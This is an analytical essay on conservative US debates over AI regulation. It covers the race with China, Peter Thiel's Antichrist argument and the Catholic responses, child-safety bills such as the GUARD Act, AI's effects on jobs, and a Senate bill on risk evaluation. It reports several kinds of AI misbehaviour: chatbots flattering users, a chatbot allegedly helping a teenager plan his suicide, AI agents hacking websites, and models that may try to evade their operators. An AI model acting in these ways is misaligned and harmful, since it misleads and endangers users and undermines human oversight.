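The reasons for the lead complicate the argument. Brookings finds that Chinese labs lack computing power, partly because they have less capital and partly because of American export controls on advanced chips. Those controls heavily regulate what American companies may sell. In December 2025 Trump loosened them, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Sacks has argued that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and deny revenue to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. That may be sound commercial strategy,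 but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that a lead of a few months is too valuable to risk for a safety test.

The country with the best model may not gain the most power from AI either. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as competing "on a different axis," by spreading cheap models that are nearly as good and that anyone can download and run. China pairs them with its strength in wireless networks and device manufacturing, especially in developing countries. The Council on Foreign Relations also cautions that the United States and China "will not necessarily become the largest economic beneficiaries" of AI just because they lead at the frontier. If adoption matters more than invention, a delay in training the next model does less harm than the tech right supposes. But restrictions on how hospitals and factories use AI would then do more harm, so this evidence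 does not favor regulation in general.

Chinese labs would certainly keep working if American ones stopped, though perhaps not at the same speed. They want American chips, and they learn from American models. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. On July 17, 2026, President Xi Jinping called for global governance of AI at a conference in Shanghai. Faggioli (2026), in *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, reports that Catholic observers disagree about whether China is sincere. Xi gave up nothing by making the speech, so it is poor evidence that China would accept inspections, but it gives American officials a reason to ask China whether it would.

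### Which rules would slow America down?

In March 2026, the White House again warned that conflicting state laws "would undermine American innovation," according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s AI race against China gets a boost*. There is little direct evidence because most American AI laws are new, but Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers a partial comparison. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that it drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and cut the arrival of new ones by half. So rules can do real damage to an industry. However, many app makers are small, while the few companies that build frontier models can afford lawyers to help them comply.

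China's own rules complicate the case against regulation. Since August 2023 its government has required companies to submit security assessments and register their algorithms for many public chatbots. In December 2025 regulators also proposed requiring a guardian's consent before companies offer minors emotional companionship from a chatbot. The 2023 rules serve censorship and may well have slowed Chinese labs, but those labs are still only months behind American ones.

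How much a rule burdens an AI company depends mostly on which part of the company's work it affects. An age limit on AI companions (chatbots designed or used as friends, confidants or romantic partners) applies after a company has trained its model. The company has to check ages and loses some customers, but its researchers can carry on as before. Requiring a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine burdens the company even less.

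Testing before release falls somewhere in between. Under Trump's voluntary scheme, a developer can work on its next model during the 30 days before release, so the delays do not add up across models.

A rule that slows research itself is different, because the delay grows each year. If America were six months ahead, both countries were advancing at the same pace, and a new rule made American progress 10% slower, America would lose a little over a month of its lead each year and all of it in five years. A government order to stop training for six months could eliminate the lead in that time. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to letting the government block training, and to any approval system with slow reviewers, but a very weak objection to age limits.

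Supporters of a power to block training reply that a lead is useful partly because it gives the leader time to be cautious, and that a model its own developer cannot control would not make America stronger. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks it is that a developer will lose control of a model. The Action Plan does not dismiss the possibility. According to AGORA's summary, its priorities include research on interpreting models, testing them and assessing their risks to national security.

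### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, has a religious argument against regulating AI that would apply even if China did not exist. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2024), he granted that the dangers are real, listing nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI-guided weapons as threats to human survival. He even thought effective altruists were "winning the argument" about AI in Silicon Valley. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. Thiel complained that they had left out a danger just as large, a "totalitarian one-world government." He argued that only such a government could stop dangerous technology everywhere, so people who fear the technology will be drawn toward it, and that nobody could reverse it once it existed.

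In Christian tradition, the ruler of this government is the Antichrist, a final tyrant who appears before the end of the world. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes four talks in which Thiel relied on 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where destruction arrives while people are speaking of "peace and safety." Thiel inferred that the Antichrist will win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering protection from it. He said that the Antichrist in this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science." He called Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who write about the risks of AI, and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires" of the Antichrist.

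*EA as Antichrist*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an economic premise behind this position. Thiel believes that stagnation leads to conflict because people fight over limited resources, and that only AI seems able to produce technological growth soon. If he is right, halting AI would cause some of the violence that its critics hope to prevent.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe published a version in First Things, a conservative religious journal, as "Voyages to the End of the World" (2025). In a critical essay, *Corrupting the Katechon* (2026), the theologian Douglas Farrow explains that they pose a choice between "Antichrist or Armageddon" and urge Christians to refuse both, trusting in new technology to prevent them. Farrow's title refers to the katechon, Saint Paul's term for whatever holds back the Antichrist.

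Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* traces the fear of a single world ruler to the four beasts in the Book of Daniel. As a political argument, Thiel's version has most force against a global ban on AI enforced by one authority. It has almost none against a Utah law on chatbots, or even a federal license, because dozens of separate national regulators are not a world government. To extend it to such rules, Thiel would have to show that national rules usually grow into global ones. His argument is also hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, because "global dominance" by one country is closer to a one-world state than anything Utah has proposed. Thiel is aware of this difficulty, and in the 2025 lectures he called the American empire the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist.

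### The Catholic replies, and what Thiel answered

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who advises the Vatican on technology, called Thiel a heretic in an essay whose subtitle asked whether he should burn at the stake. Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026) says it is unclear whether Benanti was joking. Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic*, by the journalist Sandro Magister, summarizes Benanti's argument that companies such as Palantir have created a new kind of sovereignty based on computing power. In this account, institutions that adopt Palantir's tools also accept Thiel's view that society is "incapable of self-government" and needs an elite to impose order.

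Magister also reports Benanti as saying that Thiel looks for salvation in a despotic world government, which Thiel says he fears. That reading is hard to defend from the lectures. The point about Palantir is stronger, because a company that helps governments combine and search personal data is building something a world tyrant would need.

Farrow thinks the choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon is a false dilemma. He argues that in the Bible the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and meets his fate there, so nobody can choose one over the other, and technology cannot summon or restrain either. He adds that "deploying Christian symbols to express a thought does not make the thought Christian." The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro made a related criticism in a text that Astrid carries, suggesting that Thiel turns the end times into a political chronology.

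Word on Fire's Catholic essay *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley* (2026) goes back to the letters of John, where the word "antichrist" first appears. John applied it to people who denied that Jesus had come "in the flesh." That test would cast more suspicion on people who hope to upload their minds and leave the body behind than on regulators. But the essay does not accuse techno-optimists in return, concluding that they can be "anti-human" without being demonic.

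Thiel replied in July 2026 with *The Pope and the Antichrist*, his second First Things essay with Wolfe. It opens with the priest who had asked whether Thiel should be burned, then argues that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times. Benedict did speak in 2018 of the "spiritual power of Antichrist." Thiel and Wolfe suggest that Benedict saw a likeness to the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who sought world peace through a shared global ethic.

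The essay is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a serious Christian shouldn't discuss the Antichrist. It does not answer Benanti's argument about Palantir or Farrow's about the false dilemma, and it mentions AI only as one of several dangers that young people fear. The argument linking "peace and safety" to AI regulation still depends on the lectures.

Thiel was cruder at the Aspen Ideas Festival on June 30, where he said that Pope Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists" because the encyclical might restrain Americans but not Chinese leaders. The audience laughed, according to the National Catholic Reporter, which quotes Faggioli's objection that Thiel treats anyone who is not an ally as working for the enemy. The insult reflects a common worry that the United States would slow down while China did not. In Nashville that fall, Thiel claimed that Leo had taken up AI to distract from the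 Church's sexual abuse scandals, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

Thiel's opponents attack motives too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. The resemblance is a reason to suspect Thiel's motives, but it does not refute his argument. Lichtenberg argues more persuasively that the theory ends discussion, because people cannot negotiate the details of a safety law with someone they regard as an agent of the Antichrist.

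### Did Vance change his mind?

JD Vance once worked for Thiel, who gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Vance credits Thiel with influencing his path to the Catholic Church, but Thiel worried in his 2025 lectures that Vance was "too close to the Pope." Vance has spoken about AI in both Thiel's terms and the Pope's.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, JD Vance said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety." He also promised to put American workers at the center of AI policy. In March he told the American Dynamism Summit, an event run by Andreessen's firm, that he was a "proud member of both tribes," the populists and the techno-optimists. He argued that cheap labor had hurt both groups by holding down wages and giving companies less reason to innovate.

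Vance told Ross Douthat in a May 2025 interview that he was less worried about jobs than about loneliness, dating and teenagers who confide in chatbots. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might keep going and leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. He thought the Church was better equipped than the government to provide moral leadership.

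A year later Vance called Leo's encyclical "very profound." In September 2026, he told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that he had sensed "really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies. Mitchell (2026), in *Vance Sees 'Really Weird, Dark Spiritual Energy' Around AI*, reports that he cited employees weeping at burial ceremonies for retired models, although the event she identifies was a 2025 "funeral" that fans held for Claude 3 Sonnet. His other example was a friend's wife who had used a chatbot as a marriage counselor until the couple realized that it always told her she was right, which he called "kind of satanic."

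Vance's language changed, but his policy did not visibly change with it. In the meantime the administration had ordered lawsuits against state AI laws and ruled out mandatory licensing, and by Mitchell's account Vance proposed no new rule in the September interview. He may have argued for one in private, since a vice president can hardly contradict the president in public. But the interview with Douthat suggests he saw little conflict between his language and his policy. He had left the moral question largely to the Church and kept the contest with China for the government, which lets him denounce the spirit of the industry while supporting its growth.

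### Musk's fear of extinction

Elon Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause. That July he launched his own AI company, xAI. He said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that seemed unrealistic, so he would try to build a safer version that cared about truth and found humanity interesting. However, any laboratory can use this reasoning, and each new entrant makes a pause less realistic.

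Musk has supported some state AI rules and opposed others. In August 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. Musk's company xAI later sued California over a law requiring disclosure of training data, and Colorado over its AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in automated decisions. Someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction can consistently support a law like SB 1047 and oppose the other two.

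Tuddenham reports that in September 2026 Musk also backed a call by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the pace at which models gain new abilities. That puts Musk at odds with Thiel, although both belong to the tech right and take the danger of AI seriously.

### Conservatives who want both

Some conservatives value national power but don't rank it above everything else. The American Conservative calls its version of this position "AI realism." The magazine agrees that America should build and that company founders are often right about stagnation and bureaucracy, but it argues that skill at running companies doesn't qualify anyone to decide questions about family, duty or the Constitution. It wants America to remain "the kind of civilization worth winning" for. In practice, officials would have to answer for decisions about a person's liberty or livelihood,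 outsiders could audit AI systems used to exercise public power, and agencies could replace one company's model with another's.

These proposals mostly concern how governments use AI, so they would do little to slow a country in a race to train better models. The essay also does not say who should act in the hardest case, when a company is about to train a model that nobody can control.

Hawley has gone further on both fronts. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's new model alarmed American investors, he introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China, joint research there by American companies, and American investment in Chinese AI. The following week he and Sen. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged tighter controls on chip exports. The bill was so broad that critics warned Americans could face prison for downloading DeepSeek's model, and it would have cut American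 researchers off from useful Chinese work.

Still, Hawley's two positions support each other. If export controls help keep China behind, tightening them could give America time to inspect its own frontier systems. The plan depends on the controls working despite smuggling and China's efforts to make its own advanced chips, and on a president willing to enforce them.

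## What harms to children and workers can be shown, and what would conservatives do about them?

Most of the contest with China concerns the strongest models, but Hawley thinks the most dangerous place for AI is "your child's bedroom." He supports this with testimony from bereaved parents and a leaked company document. Surveys and a few experiments show that many minors confide in chatbots, but not how much harm this does.

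### How many minors use companions?

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had used companions for social interaction or relationships.

Those figures probably exaggerate the reach of apps built for companionship. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers that fall, 64% said they used chatbots, but only 9% used Character.AI, the best-known app for talking to invented characters. In February 2026 Pew reported that 12% had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) cites another study with nearly the same result, one adolescent in eight. Many of these teenagers probably started using ChatGPT for homework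 and later turned to it when they were upset.

### What the studies measured

The best-known experiments recruited adults. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may have talked to it more.

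Yutong Zhang and colleagues at Stanford faced the same difficulty when they surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily and had little human support. But Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. The experiments lasted a week at most, so companions could still comfort people in the short run and isolate them over months.

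The evidence on flattery is firmer. In a study in Science, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with more than 1,600 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel in their lives. Those who got a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. This is what Vance's friend and his wife noticed. Ambrose cites the study to show that users like affirming chatbots, but family-minded critics fear a product that people prefer even as it damages their relationships.

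None of these studies measured self-harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure whether the chatbot made them better or worse. In national surveys, the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with serious thoughts of suicide fell from 12.9% in 2021 to 10.1% in 2024, though few of them were using AI companions for most of that period. In August 2026 Ambrose fairly described the effects of companions as "under-researched", and this is especially true for children.

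### Adam Raine and Meta's guidelines

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that it discouraged him from telling them he was struggling and helped him plan his death. They testified before Hawley's Senate subcommittee in September.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It said that Adam had shown signs of risk for years, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent. Soon after the suit was filed, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and in September it introduced parental controls. Both statements could be true, because a chatbot could repeatedly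 recommend a helpline and still say something harmful later in the same conversation.

One death cannot show how often such deaths occur. But a product can be defective even if it rarely kills anyone, and a court can decide whether OpenAI was careless toward one boy without knowing how chatbots affect teenagers on average.

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document that listed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children among the acceptable behavior for its chatbots. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the examples were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them. Hawley has written that Meta authorized such conversations "to promote engagement." The document supports the charge that Meta allowed them, but the motive is Hawley's inference. Meta now requires a parent's approval before teenagers can use its AI characters,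 according to Ambrose.

### Why family-first groups want an age limit

In 2022, before AI companions became common, the Institute for Family Studies and the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, proposed that states require social media companies to verify ages, obtain a parent's consent and give parents full access to a child's account. They argued that parents could not manage alone, because companies design the products to hold a child's attention and because a child without an account is left out. The Institute has since campaigned for limits on chatbots too.

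The second reason is weaker for companions, because children don't use Character.AI to be with their friends. The first is stronger, because the product itself acts as a friend. Family-first groups also worry that children who use companions will miss the patience and forgiveness they would learn from friends who get bored, take offense and need things in return. A child could enjoy every conversation with a companion and still be worse prepared for marriage. No four-week experiment could test that claim, though Cheng's results point in the same direction.

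The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI* argues that the federal government must require AI companies to build proper safeguards because they had the chance to do so and did not.

### What the GUARD Act would do

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with Sen. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026, after what Hawley described to Fox News, in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, as a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry." The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) has three main parts:

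- Companies could not let anyone under 18 use an AI companion. They would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the owners proved they were adults, and typing in a birth date would not be enough.
- It would become a crime to offer any chatbot, companion or not, while knowing or recklessly ignoring that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves or others. The maximum fine is $250,000 per offense.
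- Every chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and none could pose as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer.

The bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show affection, respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or present itself as a character or a sentient being. It is unclear whether ChatGPT meets this definition. If it does, the bill bars teenagers from a general-purpose tool that most of them use for things other than companionship. Otherwise, the ban would not have applied to Adam Raine's use of it. The criminal provision would still apply in a case like his, but prosecutors would have to prove recklessness.

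Other members of Congress have proposed changing how chatbots treat minors instead of keeping minors out:

| Bill | Main sponsors | Approach to chatbots | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | House package that includes a chatbot bill by Rep. Erin Houchin, R-Ind. | Rules for how chatbots behave with minors, including referrals to crisis services | Passed the House in June |
| CHATBOT Act | Sens. Ted Cruz, R-Texas, and Brian Schatz, D-Hawaii | Parents set time limits and privacy settings; no targeted advertising | Introduced in April |
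| SAFE KIDS Act | Sens. John Curtis, R-Utah, and Adam Schiff, D-Calif. | Risk assessments, yearly outside audits and alerts to parents when a child is in danger | Introduced in June |
| CHAT Act 2.0 | Sens. Jon Husted, R-Ohio, and Andy Kim, D-N.J. | Users report their own age; protective settings for minors | Introduced in July |

The SAFE KIDS Act would also forbid chatbots to mimic emotion in ways that isolate children or make them dependent, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). This rule targets something close to what the family-first groups object to, without requiring a ban. However, a regulator would have to decide when a chatbot's warmth becomes manipulation, whereas an age limit depends only on the user's date of birth.

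The House and Senate have not agreed. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own in August, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless." Ambrose noted in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the GUARD Act was still waiting for a floor vote at the end of June. Hawley had demanded a vote from John Thune, the Senate majority leader.

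By mid-November senators were hoping to pass online safety legislation as part of the annual defense bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes a proposed addition by Hawley and Sen. Dick Durbin that would let victims of child sexual abuse sue platforms that recklessly facilitated it, but would not ban AI companions. This Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again.

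### Age checks, speech and lost benefits

Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies. She accepts that child suicides and other cases show a need for regulation, but argues the GUARD Act is the wrong kind. A company must check everyone's age to keep minors out, so adults would have to give up their anonymity or lose access. The digital-rights group EFF adds that millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank.

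The bill meets part of this objection. It limits what data companies may collect, forbids them to sell or share it, and accepts any commercially reasonable method of determining whether a user is an adult, which could include estimating age from a selfie. Ambrose reports that Yoti, a large provider of this service, correctly classifies 99.3% of users aged 13 to 17. But that figure counts a teenager as correctly classified if the software judges them to be under 25, so a company relying on it would turn away many young adults until they showed identification.

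Ambrose expects courts to strike the bill down on free-speech grounds because it closes off a wide range of lawful conversation, but the law is less settled than she suggests. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. In June the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but that case concerned material that states may already keep from minors, and most conversation with AI companions is not pornographic. The ban on companions therefore looks more likely to be struck down than the provisions on sexual content and self-harm.

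Ambrose also argues that a ban would take help away from children who already have little. More than 122 million Americans live where mental-health professionals are scarce, and a chatbot is available at any hour. EFF gives the example of an isolated teenager who practices conversation with one. These benefits are real, but nobody has shown that companion chatbots provide them safely to minors. The children with the fewest people to talk to may also be the most likely to become dependent on them. In late 2025, Character.AI itself stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters.

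The objection most likely to trouble conservatives is that the bill does not let parents consent to their child's use of an AI companion. The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026), by a father who uses chatbots only alongside his three children, argues that a rule suited to one household can be disastrous as national policy. Supporters can reply that parents cannot authorize a shop to sell a child whiskey, but many states let parents serve their own children alcohol at home. A conservative could therefore support an age limit and still want an exception for parental consent.

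Ambrose is a less reliable ally for those parents than she first appears. She also objects to the CHATBOT Act's logs of children's conversations, because some young people want to discuss sexuality or health without their parents knowing. Many social conservatives would see that as a reason to want them.

### Is AI taking jobs from truckers and graduates?

Hawley's claims about work are harder to support with current evidence than his claims about children. He has warned that AI will put millions out of work, including truckers, and in June he described graduates "walking the graduation stage into an uncertain job market." He also cited a report that nearly one in five workers expects AI or automation to replace them, but workers' fears don't show how likely they are to be replaced.

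He has some good evidence about young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. But their paper, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement," also counts against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment. A shortage of entry-level jobs could still do serious damage, because workers gain experience by doing junior work.

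Figures from other countries leave room for doubt about the cause. The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. A Statistics Canada study, reported by Head Topics in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that higher interest rates or a weak economy explain part of the decline. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard had earlier studied 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbots had almost no effect on their pay or hours through 2024. The worry about entry-level office jobs is therefore plausible and partly supported, but the loss of millions of jobs is still a forecast.

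Studies of which occupations use language models reveal little about trucking, because language models do not drive trucks. The industry only began hauling freight without drivers on Texas highways in 2025. Roughly two million Americans drive heavy trucks. Few have lost work to a machine so far, but a system that could do the job reliably would threaten most of them.

### Counting layoffs and reserving jobs

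In November 2025 Hawley and Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled for the same reason. The Labor Department would publish the totals.

The economic objection to the bill is that employers often cannot tell what caused a layoff. A company that lost customers and bought new software in the same year could blame either. Some employers would name AI to impress investors, and others would leave it out to avoid scrutiny from senators. New York added a question about automation to its official layoff notices in March 2025, and no employer answered yes in the first months. The totals would also miss jobs added at firms that grew because AI made their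 products cheaper. These are good reasons to distrust the numbers but weaker reasons to oppose the bill, which would cost little and help researchers who now depend largely on private payroll data.

Hawley's other proposal is much more expensive. Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* reports that he told the truckers' union he supports a law barring self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers. Driver pay and benefits are roughly 40% of the cost of running a truck, so a permanent ban could prevent large savings on nearly everything Americans buy. Advocates also say self-driving trucks will make roads safer and relieve a shortage of drivers.

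Hawley could answer that two million livelihoods are worth a few extra cents on groceries. His view of work as a calling supports that answer, though economists usually leave such reasons out. New Jersey makes a similar trade on a small scale by forbidding motorists to pump their own gas. But if driverless trucks turn out to be much safer, a ban would lead to deaths that the trucks could have prevented. Introducing them more slowly, with money for displaced drivers, would protect most current drivers without reserving the job for people forever.

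### Which of these harms come from frontier AI?

Even if conservatives won every policy fight over frontier models, AI companions could remain almost as risky for children. Character.AI already had millions of users in 2023, when its models were far weaker than those anyone can now download for free. The risk to a child comes mostly from a companion's design, including a persona that claims to care, a memory of past confessions, constant agreement, and no serious check on the user's age. A small company can build such a companion on an old model.

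The GUARD Act bars the attorney general from using it to regulate AI development in general. The act's reach is also limited, because a teenager may find a foreign website or run a model at home, where no American company checks ages.

Harm to workers depends more on how capable the models are. A weak model can draft a routine email, but a model that can do a junior analyst's work threatens that analyst's job, and each new generation can do more senior work. Self-driving trucks depend on specialized driving systems, so a pause on frontier chatbots might not delay them much. The harms most closely tied to frontier models, such as AI agents breaking into computer systems on their own, are ones that parents and unions don't usually raise.

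### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal address those dangers in a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It covers models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that excludes nearly all companion apps. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program of standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model and, on request, hand over code, training data or the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior). Companies that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

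The tests would look for "adverse AI incidents," which include loss of control, use of a model as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and a significant erosion of civil liberties or healthy labor markets, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The program could at best forecast effects on jobs, because engineers cannot test a labor market in a laboratory the way they can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack or tries to evade its operators.

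Unlike Trump's voluntary scheme, the bill would be compulsory, and it would require much deeper access. Hawley presented this modestly in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it." The bill sets no score that a model must reach, so it stops short of the approval that the Humans First letter demanded. But it asks the department to propose longer-term controls and mentions nationalization as one option.

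In September 2026, after AI agents had hacked public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their letter: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson replied to such demands that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on development would cost America its "edge to China." This bill does not propose a moratorium, so that objection does not apply to it. At Hawley's hearing on September 30, Republican Sens. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst also stressed the need to keep up with China.

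Hawley announced another bill that week, which would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He compared AI agents to any other product that might crash a hospital's emergency room. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified at the hearing that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to apply to a machine. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage even if it was careful. That would give companies a stronger reason to prevent accidents than Hawley's recklessness standard, but it would be harder on small developers.

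Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing group Apollo Research, wanted evaluators to test a model during its development and while the company uses it internally. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill makes testing a condition of deployment, but a developer may have been running the model on its own systems for months before deploying it.
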